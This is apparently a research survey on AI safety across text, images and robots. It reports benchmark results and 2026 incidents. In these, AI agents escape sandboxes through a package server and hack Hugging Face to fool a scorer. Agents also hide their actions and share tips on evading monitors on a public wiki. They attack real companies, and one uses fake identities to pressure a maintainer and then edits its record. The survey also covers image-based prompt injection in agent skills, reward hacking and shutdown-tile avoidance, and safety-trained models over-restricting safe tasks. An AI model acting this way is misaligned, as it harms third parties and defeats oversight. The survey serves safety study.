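P(success) = P(understands the request) × P(complies, having understood).

The first probability is usually close to 1 with plain text, but with images it is lower for older models and rises as models improve. A newer model can therefore be less safe with images than an older one, even if both are equally willing to comply.

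Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate of image attacks tripled while that of text attacks fell slightly, which fits this pattern. This doesn't prove the explanation, because Ford and colleagues had no information about how OpenAI trained the models. OpenAI might have changed how the models respond to images in other ways.

The gap between text and images also narrowed in the Qwen models that Shi and colleagues tested, but for a different reason. When the text stated the danger, the success rate fell from 70% for Qwen2-VL to 55% for Qwen2.5-VL and 33% for Qwen3-VL. When the danger was mainly in the image, the rate was 37% for the first two models and 29% for the third. The difference shrank from 32 points to 4, mainly because the newer models became much better at refusing dangerous text. Newer models seem to treat text and images more equally, but this can mean either that text has become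 safer or that images have become more dangerous.

More capable models may also use images to recognise when to be careful. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations about photographs and a second version of each that describes the relevant parts of the scene in text. The user's harmful aim emerges gradually in some conversations, while in others the user states it at the start and then asks questions that would otherwise seem innocent. Another model scored the responses for appropriate caution.

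Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama-3.2-90B were more cautious with the images than with the text versions in both kinds of conversation, even though the text had already picked out the details that mattered. The same Llama model was the exception in Zhu and colleagues' test, so its better performance with images is less likely to be chance. The much smaller LLaVA-7B was slightly more cautious with images when the harmful aim emerged gradually, but less cautious when the user stated it at the start.

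Some of the extra caution was probably indiscriminate. Liu and colleagues also tested harmless versions of the conversations, and in those matching the second kind, Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly less helpful when given images. A model that responds more cautiously to any image would score well on the harmful conversations without interpreting the situation any more accurately.

### Chatting and acting

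Many of these tests consist of one request and one answer, so they may understate the risk in longer conversations. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 15% of the time with a single request and 51% in eight-turn conversations. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate rose from 17% to 43%. The conversations also used persuasive techniques that the single requests lacked, so length can't account for the whole increase.

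The pictures may have contributed little to that increase. Zhu and colleagues also tried four-turn conversations with an image of random noise, and in 11 of 14 open models these succeeded more often than a single request with a relevant picture. How the conversation develops seems to matter more than whether the image is relevant.

For an agent that acts on a computer, the attacker is often someone other than the user. *MMSKILLRISK* (2026), from researchers at Zhejiang University and other institutions, studies this situation using skills, which are packages of instructions and example images that people download to help an agent with a particular kind of task. The researchers planted unauthorised instructions in the text or images of otherwise useful skills and gave the agents ordinary work to do in isolated test environments. An attack counted as successful only if the agent submitted the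 unauthorised operation.

Across 108 cases and nine combinations of model and harness, attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time through images and 26.7% through text. Images were more effective in all nine combinations.

| Model | Harness | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 59.3% | 81.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Codex | 32.4% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 36.1% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 14.8% | 38.0% |
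| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 13.0% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Codex | 13.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Claude Code | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 42.6% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 8.3% | 12.0% |

The effect of image input depended heavily on the harness. For the three models tested with both Codex and Claude Code, using images instead of text raised the success rate by an average of 25 points in Codex but only 9 in Claude Code. With text, Codex was the safer harness for two of the three. Changing the surrounding software might therefore remove much of the danger of image input.

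The researchers also recorded whether agents noticed the planted instruction, which gives measured values for both probabilities in the formula. In Claude Code, Kimi K2.6 noticed it in 53.7% of cases and acted on it in about 95% of those. The newer Kimi K3 noticed it in 99.1% of cases but acted on it in only about 18% of those. Kimi K2.6 was protected mainly because it often missed the instruction, and it would lose this protection if its reading improved. Kimi K3's protection has a much better basis, since it usually didn't follow the instruction even after reading it.

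However, the text version stated the unauthorised instruction openly, whereas the image version disguised it and came with supporting text that directed the agent to the picture. Without the supporting text, the success rate of images against Kimi K3 fell to 7.4% in Codex and 1.9% in Claude Code, below the rates for plain text. The 16-point overall difference therefore combines the effects of the image, the disguise and the supporting text. A fairer test would disguise the text version just as carefully.

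Attackers might still prefer images because existing defences mostly check text and code. The researchers ran five security scanners on the skills, and none flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised ones. All five flagged a slightly larger share of the clean originals, so their warnings did not help find the planted images. Users might not have noticed the attack either, because in 36.5% of the image cases the agent carried it out and also finished the legitimate task.

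An agent that couldn't open images would have avoided these image attacks. But the plain text versions still worked in more than a quarter of cases, even though the requests were undisguised.

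## Safety tests of agents with bodies

An agent can refuse a harmful request more easily when the wording reveals the harm. For a robot, the danger often depends on the surroundings. Suppose someone tells a stockroom robot to stack boxes by the back door. That is often a sensible place for them, but if the door is the only fire exit, the stack could trap people in a fire. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell them apart from the wording alone.

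To avoid the mistake, the robot has to recognise that the door is an exit and that people need a clear path to it, and predict that its stack will block the path. It then has to choose a response that is safe and still gets the job done, such as stacking the boxes somewhere else instead of refusing to move them.

Coding agents have a version of this problem. "Delete the old backups" can be a routine request, but it is disastrous on a server where those backups are the only copies. A coding agent can usually find the relevant facts in text, whereas a robot may have to work them out from camera images.

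### What language models represent about physical danger

*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models represent harmful wording and harmful actions separately. It distinguishes textual danger, where the words express the harm, as in "Ignite the curtain", from physical danger, where the words are innocent but the action may cause harm, as in "Microwave an egg", since the egg may burst.

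They took 300 safe and 300 dangerous household instructions from an existing test for simulated robots. A list of 25 keywords sorted the dangerous ones into 113 textual and 187 physical cases. They ran the instructions through several language models that process only text, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family, and trained two probes on the activations. One probe separated safe instructions from textual dangers, and the other separated safe instructions from physical dangers. Each probe consists of a list of weights, so the angle θ between the two lists measures how similar the probes are:

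cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖).

An angle of 0° would mean that both probes rely on the same pattern of activations, and 90° that the patterns are unrelated. The angles were between 72° and 76° in four sizes of Qwen2.5. Part of each angle is noise, because even two probes for the same kind of danger would differ if they learned from different examples. To estimate this noise, Wang and colleagues split the dangerous instructions at random 200 times in the smallest model. The random splits gave an average angle of 60°, and none reached the 76° between the original two probes.

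The probe trained on textual danger also transferred poorly. It detected 87% to 91% of new textual cases but only 20% to 33% of physical ones. The probe trained on physical danger transferred better, detecting 68% to 85% of textual cases. The models therefore seem to represent the two kinds of danger in overlapping but different ways.

The keyword list weakens this conclusion, because any two groups sorted by vocabulary would probably produce a wider angle than two random groups, even if the model represented their danger in the same way. Many of the dangers could also be detected from vocabulary alone. A simple classifier based on which words appeared caught 70% of the physical dangers and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe instructions. A probe trained on both kinds of danger caught 79% to 82% of the physical ones and wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the safe instructions. When Wang and colleagues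 asked the language models directly whether each instruction was safe, the models caught more of the physical dangers, 85% to 96%, but also flagged 25% to 39% of the safe instructions. Llama Guard 3-1B, a filter designed for harmful text, caught no dangers of either kind.

A second test removed most of the vocabulary clues. Wang and colleagues paired household objects with places to put them, so that every object and every place appeared in both safe and dangerous pairs. The danger depended only on the combination, and the word-based classifier did no better than chance. On pairs absent from its training data, the probe ranked a random dangerous instruction above a random safe one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same procedure reached only 40% with labels unrelated to physics. On a fixed subset of 2,000 instructions, the probe missed 31% of the dangerous ones and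 flagged 35% of the safe ones. Language models that answered the question directly flagged 71% to 89% of the safe ones.

This is fairly good evidence that text-only models represent something about how objects interact, and that asking them doesn't reliably reveal it. The signal is a weak safeguard. The probe also receives no information about the surroundings, so it would give the boxes the same score in both stockrooms.

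### Plain orders to do harm

Wang and colleagues took their first set of instructions from *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a test with 750 tasks for a robot in a simulated home, of which 450 are hazardous. Yin and colleagues tested nine designs of robot planner, all built on GPT-4, on 300 short hazardous instructions, such as to break a vase, without any reminder about safety. The most cautious design refused 10% of the instructions, and six designs refused none or almost none. The designs carried out between 16% and 60% of the instructions, judged by the state of the home afterwards.

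Agents refused more often when the wording named the harm. One set of tasks came in versions ranging from concrete (putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on) to abstract (causing harm to property). ReAct, an agent that reasons before it plans, refused 19% of the most concrete versions and 48% of the most abstract. The concrete versions are closer to what a person would tell a robot to do.

A planner that doesn't carry out a dangerous order may be cautious or merely incompetent. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues compared hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar length. If θ is the chance of completing a safe task and α is the chance of noticing danger and deliberately failing, then for tasks that the planner doesn't refuse,

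P(completes a hazardous task) = θ(1 − α).

Suppose a planner completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of hazardous ones, so α is 25%. The 15-point difference counts as deliberate failure, and the planner fails another 40% of the hazardous tasks because it can't do them. Yin and colleagues concluded that poor planning explained most of the low completion rates in their test. The estimate depends on the two sets of tasks being equally difficult. Both sets average about five steps, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

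They also found that replacing GPT-4 with other language models made little difference to how cautious the agents were. *SafeMind* (2025) reports higher refusal rates for two of the designs when they ran on GPT-4o. One refused 12.7% of the short hazardous instructions, up from 5%, and the other refused 37%, up from almost none. The set-ups may have differed in other ways, but the choice of model probably matters more than the first results suggested.

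*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,350 hazardous tasks by whether the robot would harm people, its surroundings or itself. The study tested five vision-language models in 45 simulated rooms and also gave them 450 harmless tasks. The table shows results for plain instructions and omits tasks that would harm the robot itself.

| Model | Refused to harm people | Refused to damage surroundings | Carried out harm to people | Carried out damage to surroundings | Carried out harmless tasks |
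|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4V-9B | 90.0% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 11.6% | 11.3% | 14.2% | 67.1% |
| Grok-2 Vision | 60.2% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.2% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 16.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 22.0% | 70.1% |

All five models refused far more often when people would get hurt. The 11.3% rate of harm to people for GPT-4o is probably an error, because the paper's discussion gives Grok's 4.4% as the highest.

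The low rates of completed harm are not very reassuring. Gemini wrote a coherent plan for 63% of the instructions to hurt someone, but the simulated robot carried out only 0.2%. Liu and colleagues note that execution can fail because the simulator doesn't support an action. This is a more plausible explanation than caution, since Gemini had already written the plans. GLM carried out few instructions, whether harmful or harmless. A more capable robot body could complete many of these failed plans.

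### Newer models and ordinary jobs

Leading models now rarely accept openly harmful goals. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,632 tasks with images of homes, workplaces and public spaces. In 540 of these, the model receives a sequence of images of a job in progress and must choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a person. The whole decision counts as correct only if the model also identifies any risk and proposes a suitable next action. In the stockroom with one exit, the right choice would be to proceed with precautions.

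The table shows results for the 540 tasks with image sequences. A model "accepts" a harmful goal if it chooses to proceed when it should refuse.

| Model | Accepts harmful goals | Restricts safe tasks | Whole decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 42.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 26.3% | 57.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model for robots | 83.5% | 1.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.5% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
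| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 0.0% | 71.9% | 24.6% |

The contrast with the planners of 2024 is large, but the tests differ. Cui and colleagues make models choose from a set of responses that includes refusal, which may prompt caution. A low acceptance rate also isn't enough to show good judgement. After safety training, Qwen3.5-2B no longer accepted any harmful goals, but it put unnecessary restrictions on almost three quarters of safe tasks. The small robot model is more worrying, because developers are likely to want small models that can run on the robot itself.

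Even models that recognise a danger often handle it badly. When image sequences called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra both chose the right response and identified the risk, it still proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of cases.

In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in ordinary household jobs, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast. The tasks include no harmful requests, but the homes contain an average of 12 potential hazards each, such as a metal spoon left in the microwave. The models received a full written description of the home and wrote a plan, which a text-based simulator carried out. Every task had a safe plan. These results are for prompts without safety guidance.

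| Model | Finished the task | Finished without a hazard | Caused a hazard, finished or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 26% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 11% | 65% |

Mistral-7B finished far fewer tasks than Gemini but caused hazards about as often. A robot's incompetence may protect people when someone orders it to do harm, but it doesn't prevent accidents. Some of the hazards counted are minor, such as leaving a cupboard open.

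The models were much better at recognising unsafe actions than at avoiding them in their plans. When Farag and colleagues described a single action and asked whether it was safe, GPT-5-mini recognised 97.4% of the unsafe ones. If it independently avoided each of 12 hazards with that probability, it would get through a task without any hazard 0.974¹² ≈ 73% of the time. It actually did so 30% of the time. The small chance of missing each hazard therefore can't explain most of the failures. A better explanation is that the question about a single action included a safety reminder and directed the model's attention to the danger, while the request for a plan did neither.

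Guidance helped. GPT-5-mini avoided every hazard in 70% of tasks when it was given safety guidelines, examples of safe plans and an instruction to review its own plan, but it finished only 61% of the tasks. Gemini did best, finishing 78% of tasks while avoiding every hazard.

The models in this test had no cameras and moved nothing, so their mistakes cannot have come from poor vision or clumsy movement. A text-only agent planning for a robot would make the same mistakes.

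Developers also run their own tests. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The company calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model so far, both at following safety constraints and in tests with people nearby. That claim compares the model only with the company's earlier ones, so it gives little information about how often accidents would happen in a home.

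### Classic robot-style failures in text

Some safety failures first studied in moving agents also occur when a language model reads a map made of characters and writes its next move. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of small tests in which an agent moves around a grid and collects a visible reward. In some of the tests, a hidden score measures whether the agent did what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these tests into text.

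In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini found an arrow and kept stepping onto it and back off. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut reduces the visible reward only while a supervisor is present, but the designer never wants the agent to take it. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes dry tomatoes appear watered. The off-switch test measures whether the agent avoids a tile that may shut it down.

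| Test | GPT-5-mini, visible | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Off-switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Both models did better on the visible reward than on the hidden goal in the first two tests. But Qwen completed proper laps in Boat Race. Qwen also scored high on the hidden goal in the off-switch test, but only by accident. It mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect, walked into it, and concluded that it had picked the tile up.

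The prompts didn't state the goal or explain the rewards, so some of these failures may be due to confusion about the task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That was still less than half the Thinking version's score without the instruction.

Their training experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to maximise the visible reward. Before training, the models' visible and hidden scores were both poor, with no such gap between them. Afterwards, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of visible reward in Boat Race, while their hidden scores stayed near zero out of a possible 50 or so. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model's visible score reached roughly 40 and its hidden score 25, although the researchers had to stop its training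 early.

Çağatan and Zhao used the training method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, with four attempts in each group. If a model completes a lap in one attempt out of 1,000, only about one group in 250 will contain a lap to reinforce. The model finds the back-and-forth trick immediately, so it settles on that. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, and letting it remember more of its moves, but it still settled on the shortcut in Absent Supervisor. Training did improve performance in a test with rearranged obstacles, where the visible reward matched the designer's goal.

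These results suggest that an agent's tendency to pursue a faulty reward doesn't depend on having a body or a camera, though a body would change the consequences of the failure. The evidence comes only from small grids, and Çağatan and Zhao didn't test whether the same models would behave this way when writing code. They also didn't compare the text grids with pictures of the same grids, so the experiment can't show whether text or pictures make the problem worse.

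### From simulated rooms to real ones

Low refusal rates have different implications for weak and capable robots. For an agent that receives a harmful order,

P(harm done) = P(doesn't refuse) × P(succeeds, having tried).

Suppose an early robot refuses 5% of harmful orders and succeeds at 10% of those it attempts, so it carries out 9.5% of all harmful orders. Its successor refuses 50% but succeeds at 90% of those it attempts, so it carries out 45%. A developer who tracked only refusals would report a large improvement, even though the successor carries out nearly five times as many harmful orders because it is more capable.

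Real robots are already much better at some tasks than others. In trials on real robots, GPT-6 Astra was good at placing rigid objects but never inserted a plug. A robot at that level could easily stack boxes in front of an exit, even if it couldn't do most household work. Astra's low rate of accepting harmful goals would do little to prevent this, because someone could ask for the boxes to be moved without intending any harm.

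Simulated tests partly address the complaint that researchers neglect physical AI, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that these tests remain concentrated in household simulators. Farag and colleagues caution that their test doesn't certify a robot as ready for use. Simulated accidents also lack the irreversibility, speed and force of real ones, and a simulator that records only whether a cup ended up on a table captures none of these. An arm moving at one metre a second travels a metre while its planner spends a second computing the next move, and doubling the arm's speed quadruples its kinetic energy.

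Simulations can overstate the danger too, because they often leave out safeguards that a real robot would have. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational layers of protection, none of which is a perfect barrier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends separate low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. Such a controller could stop an arm from crushing someone's hand even if the planner made a bad decision, but it would not stop the robot from blocking the fire exit, because the robot can do that with slow, gentle movements and no collisions.

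## What agents working through text have done

In 2026, two AI developers and a government institute published detailed accounts of agents that had broken into real computer systems or tried to deceive real people. None of these agents had a body. They acted by writing commands, code and messages, which computers carried out. Nobody set up a comparison, as an experiment would require, but the accounts record effects on real organisations, which simulated tests can't do.

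### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that they were its own.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with tools such as a command line and a way to install software. They weren't supposed to reach the internet or each other. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards used in its public products to measure the models'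 full ability. The sandboxes still had one opening, an internal server from which the agents fetched software packages.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to get online through the package server, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a different file left a note on the server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board.

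OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. In early July, the agents' traffic knocked out the server, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline and repaired it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

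METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what happened next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

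Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the test requires. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the program, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked.

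The agents broke into another company's systems to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, wasn't in OpenAI's version of the test. They could have submitted their flags and passed.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. Once the agents could run their own code on one of the company's machines, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, according to METR. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They took part because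 they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The agents also divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but produce useful information.

The attack did limited damage. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity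 tests. Schneier also asks why the US authorities aren't charging OpenAI with a crime, and compares the attack to the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

The evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible is strong. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after detecting the intrusion. METR's figures for what the agents did are less certain. OpenAI chose the period METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions. The records were also so long that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident it would have caught them.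 About 7% of the records also contained small falsifications the agents had made while testing ways to hide their actions.

### Other agents under test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, everything was simulated and the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without escaping the test environment.

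In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's website had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its reasoning, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them. The agent collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the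 computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

The third organisation's attacker was an unreleased research model. It scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application, and stopped when it identified the target as real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Both claims favour Anthropic, and the first doesn't fit the Opus 4.7 runs very well, because that model carried on after its false belief had been corrected. Anthropic does say that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

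The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35.

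In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but says that several came close to succeeding.

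Nobody had told the agent either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. This mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The attack on the open-source project failed because it needed a person's approval and that person refused. Coefficient Giving described this protection for physical harm, but here it worked against a digital attack. In the persuasion trials, text shifted average opinion, but that result couldn't have been used to predict how an experienced maintainer would respond to a suspicious request. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the agent that published the package didn't have to persuade anyone, since the computers at the other end ran the code automatically.

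### Agents with ordinary tasks

All the agents in those security tests had instructions to hack something, if only a simulated target, but the agent in the Australian Medicare case did not. According to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, it gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal while researching public health spending. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

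The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to the government disclosure reported in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), and OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI says it learned of the access only in August. Internal messages covered in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also point to delays and worry within the government.

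At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". He agreed that the agency might never have discovered it if OpenAI hadn't sent an email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

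Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a private message board for about two months. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered this and counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

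About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. That is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can pick a username, but it fits the message boards that OpenAI found on its server. The direct harm was small, mostly an invasion of a volunteer website and the time its moderators spent cleaning up. The case matters more because the agents didn't break in but could talk to each other through a page open to everybody, so a developer who blocked only hacking wouldn't have prevented it.

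### Whether any of this needed images

Probably none of these agents needed to process images. None of the published accounts describes a step that depended on a model interpreting a picture.

The nearest thing to an exception came in the Hugging Face attack, when agents used an outside website that takes screenshots and one screenshot contained data they wanted. OpenAI says the agents recovered the data either by optical character recognition, which converts a picture of words into text, or by decoding the pixels directly. Ordinary programs can do both, so a model that reads only text could have run one and read the result. But some of the agents had access to a web browser, and the accounts don't rule out that a model looked at a picture.

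In these cases, text and connected tools were enough for agents to break into a company, publish a harmful package and pressure a stranger. The cases don't show that training on text alone would have produced these abilities, and nobody has published results on the same tasks from a model trained only on text.

The agents' network connections mattered more than the kind of input they received. Anthropic's agents reached real companies through a connection that nobody knew was open, and AISI's agents did so through one that AISI had opened on purpose. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet but left them a server they needed for their work. The agents used the server first as a message board and then to get out of their isolated environment. This is a problem for the argument that confinement makes text-only agents safe, because an agent that does useful work usually needs a connection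 to at least one other system. Neither a robot arm nor a camera would have made a difference to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

The most serious harm attributed to text came through conversation, and much of it is still alleged rather than proven. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discussed his plans with him over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had got around the chatbot's safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

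Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over severe mental health crises. In December, the estate of an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and then himself.

An earlier group of cases concerned Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot was responsible.

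If the allegations are true, a system with no connected tools can contribute to a person's death. The chatbots in these cases could only reply to their users, a setup that Amodei and colleagues thought had relatively limited potential to cause harm. However, not all of the chatbots were text-only. The Raines say in their complaint that their son also sent ChatGPT photographs, so their case also raises the question of whether image input made things better or worse.

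Causation is hard to establish because so many people use these systems. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It was then reporting about 800 million weekly users, so this comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

Some of these deaths would have happened even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, or helped on the whole. But so many people are at risk that even a very small effect could cause or prevent many deaths.

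### Injuries from cars and robots

Physical systems have a longer record of deaths than agents working through text, and courts or regulators have examined more of that record. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver wasn't watching the road. Ordinary industrial robots have also killed people for decades. A study of US workplace records found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017.

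Automated driving has the best official figures. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 130 crashes over about ten months. Nobody was hurt in 108 of them, and one caused a serious injury. The total has grown a great deal since, and so has the number of automated cars.

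The regulator warned people not to use those counts to compare companies, because it didn't know how many miles each company's cars had driven. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, estimated that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A company's study of its own product deserves some caution, but a fleet can have many crashes and still be safer than the human drivers it replaces.

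Little of this applies to robots run by language models, because automated cars mostly use software built for driving and the robots in the workplace records repeated fixed movements. There appears to be no official count of injuries from robots controlled by language models, and no injury that investigators have traced to such a model's decision. The most likely reason is that few of these robots work near the public. Models often caused hazards in simulated kitchens, so the absence of recorded injuries is poor evidence that the robots would be safe in real kitchens.

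### Why the records don't produce a ranking

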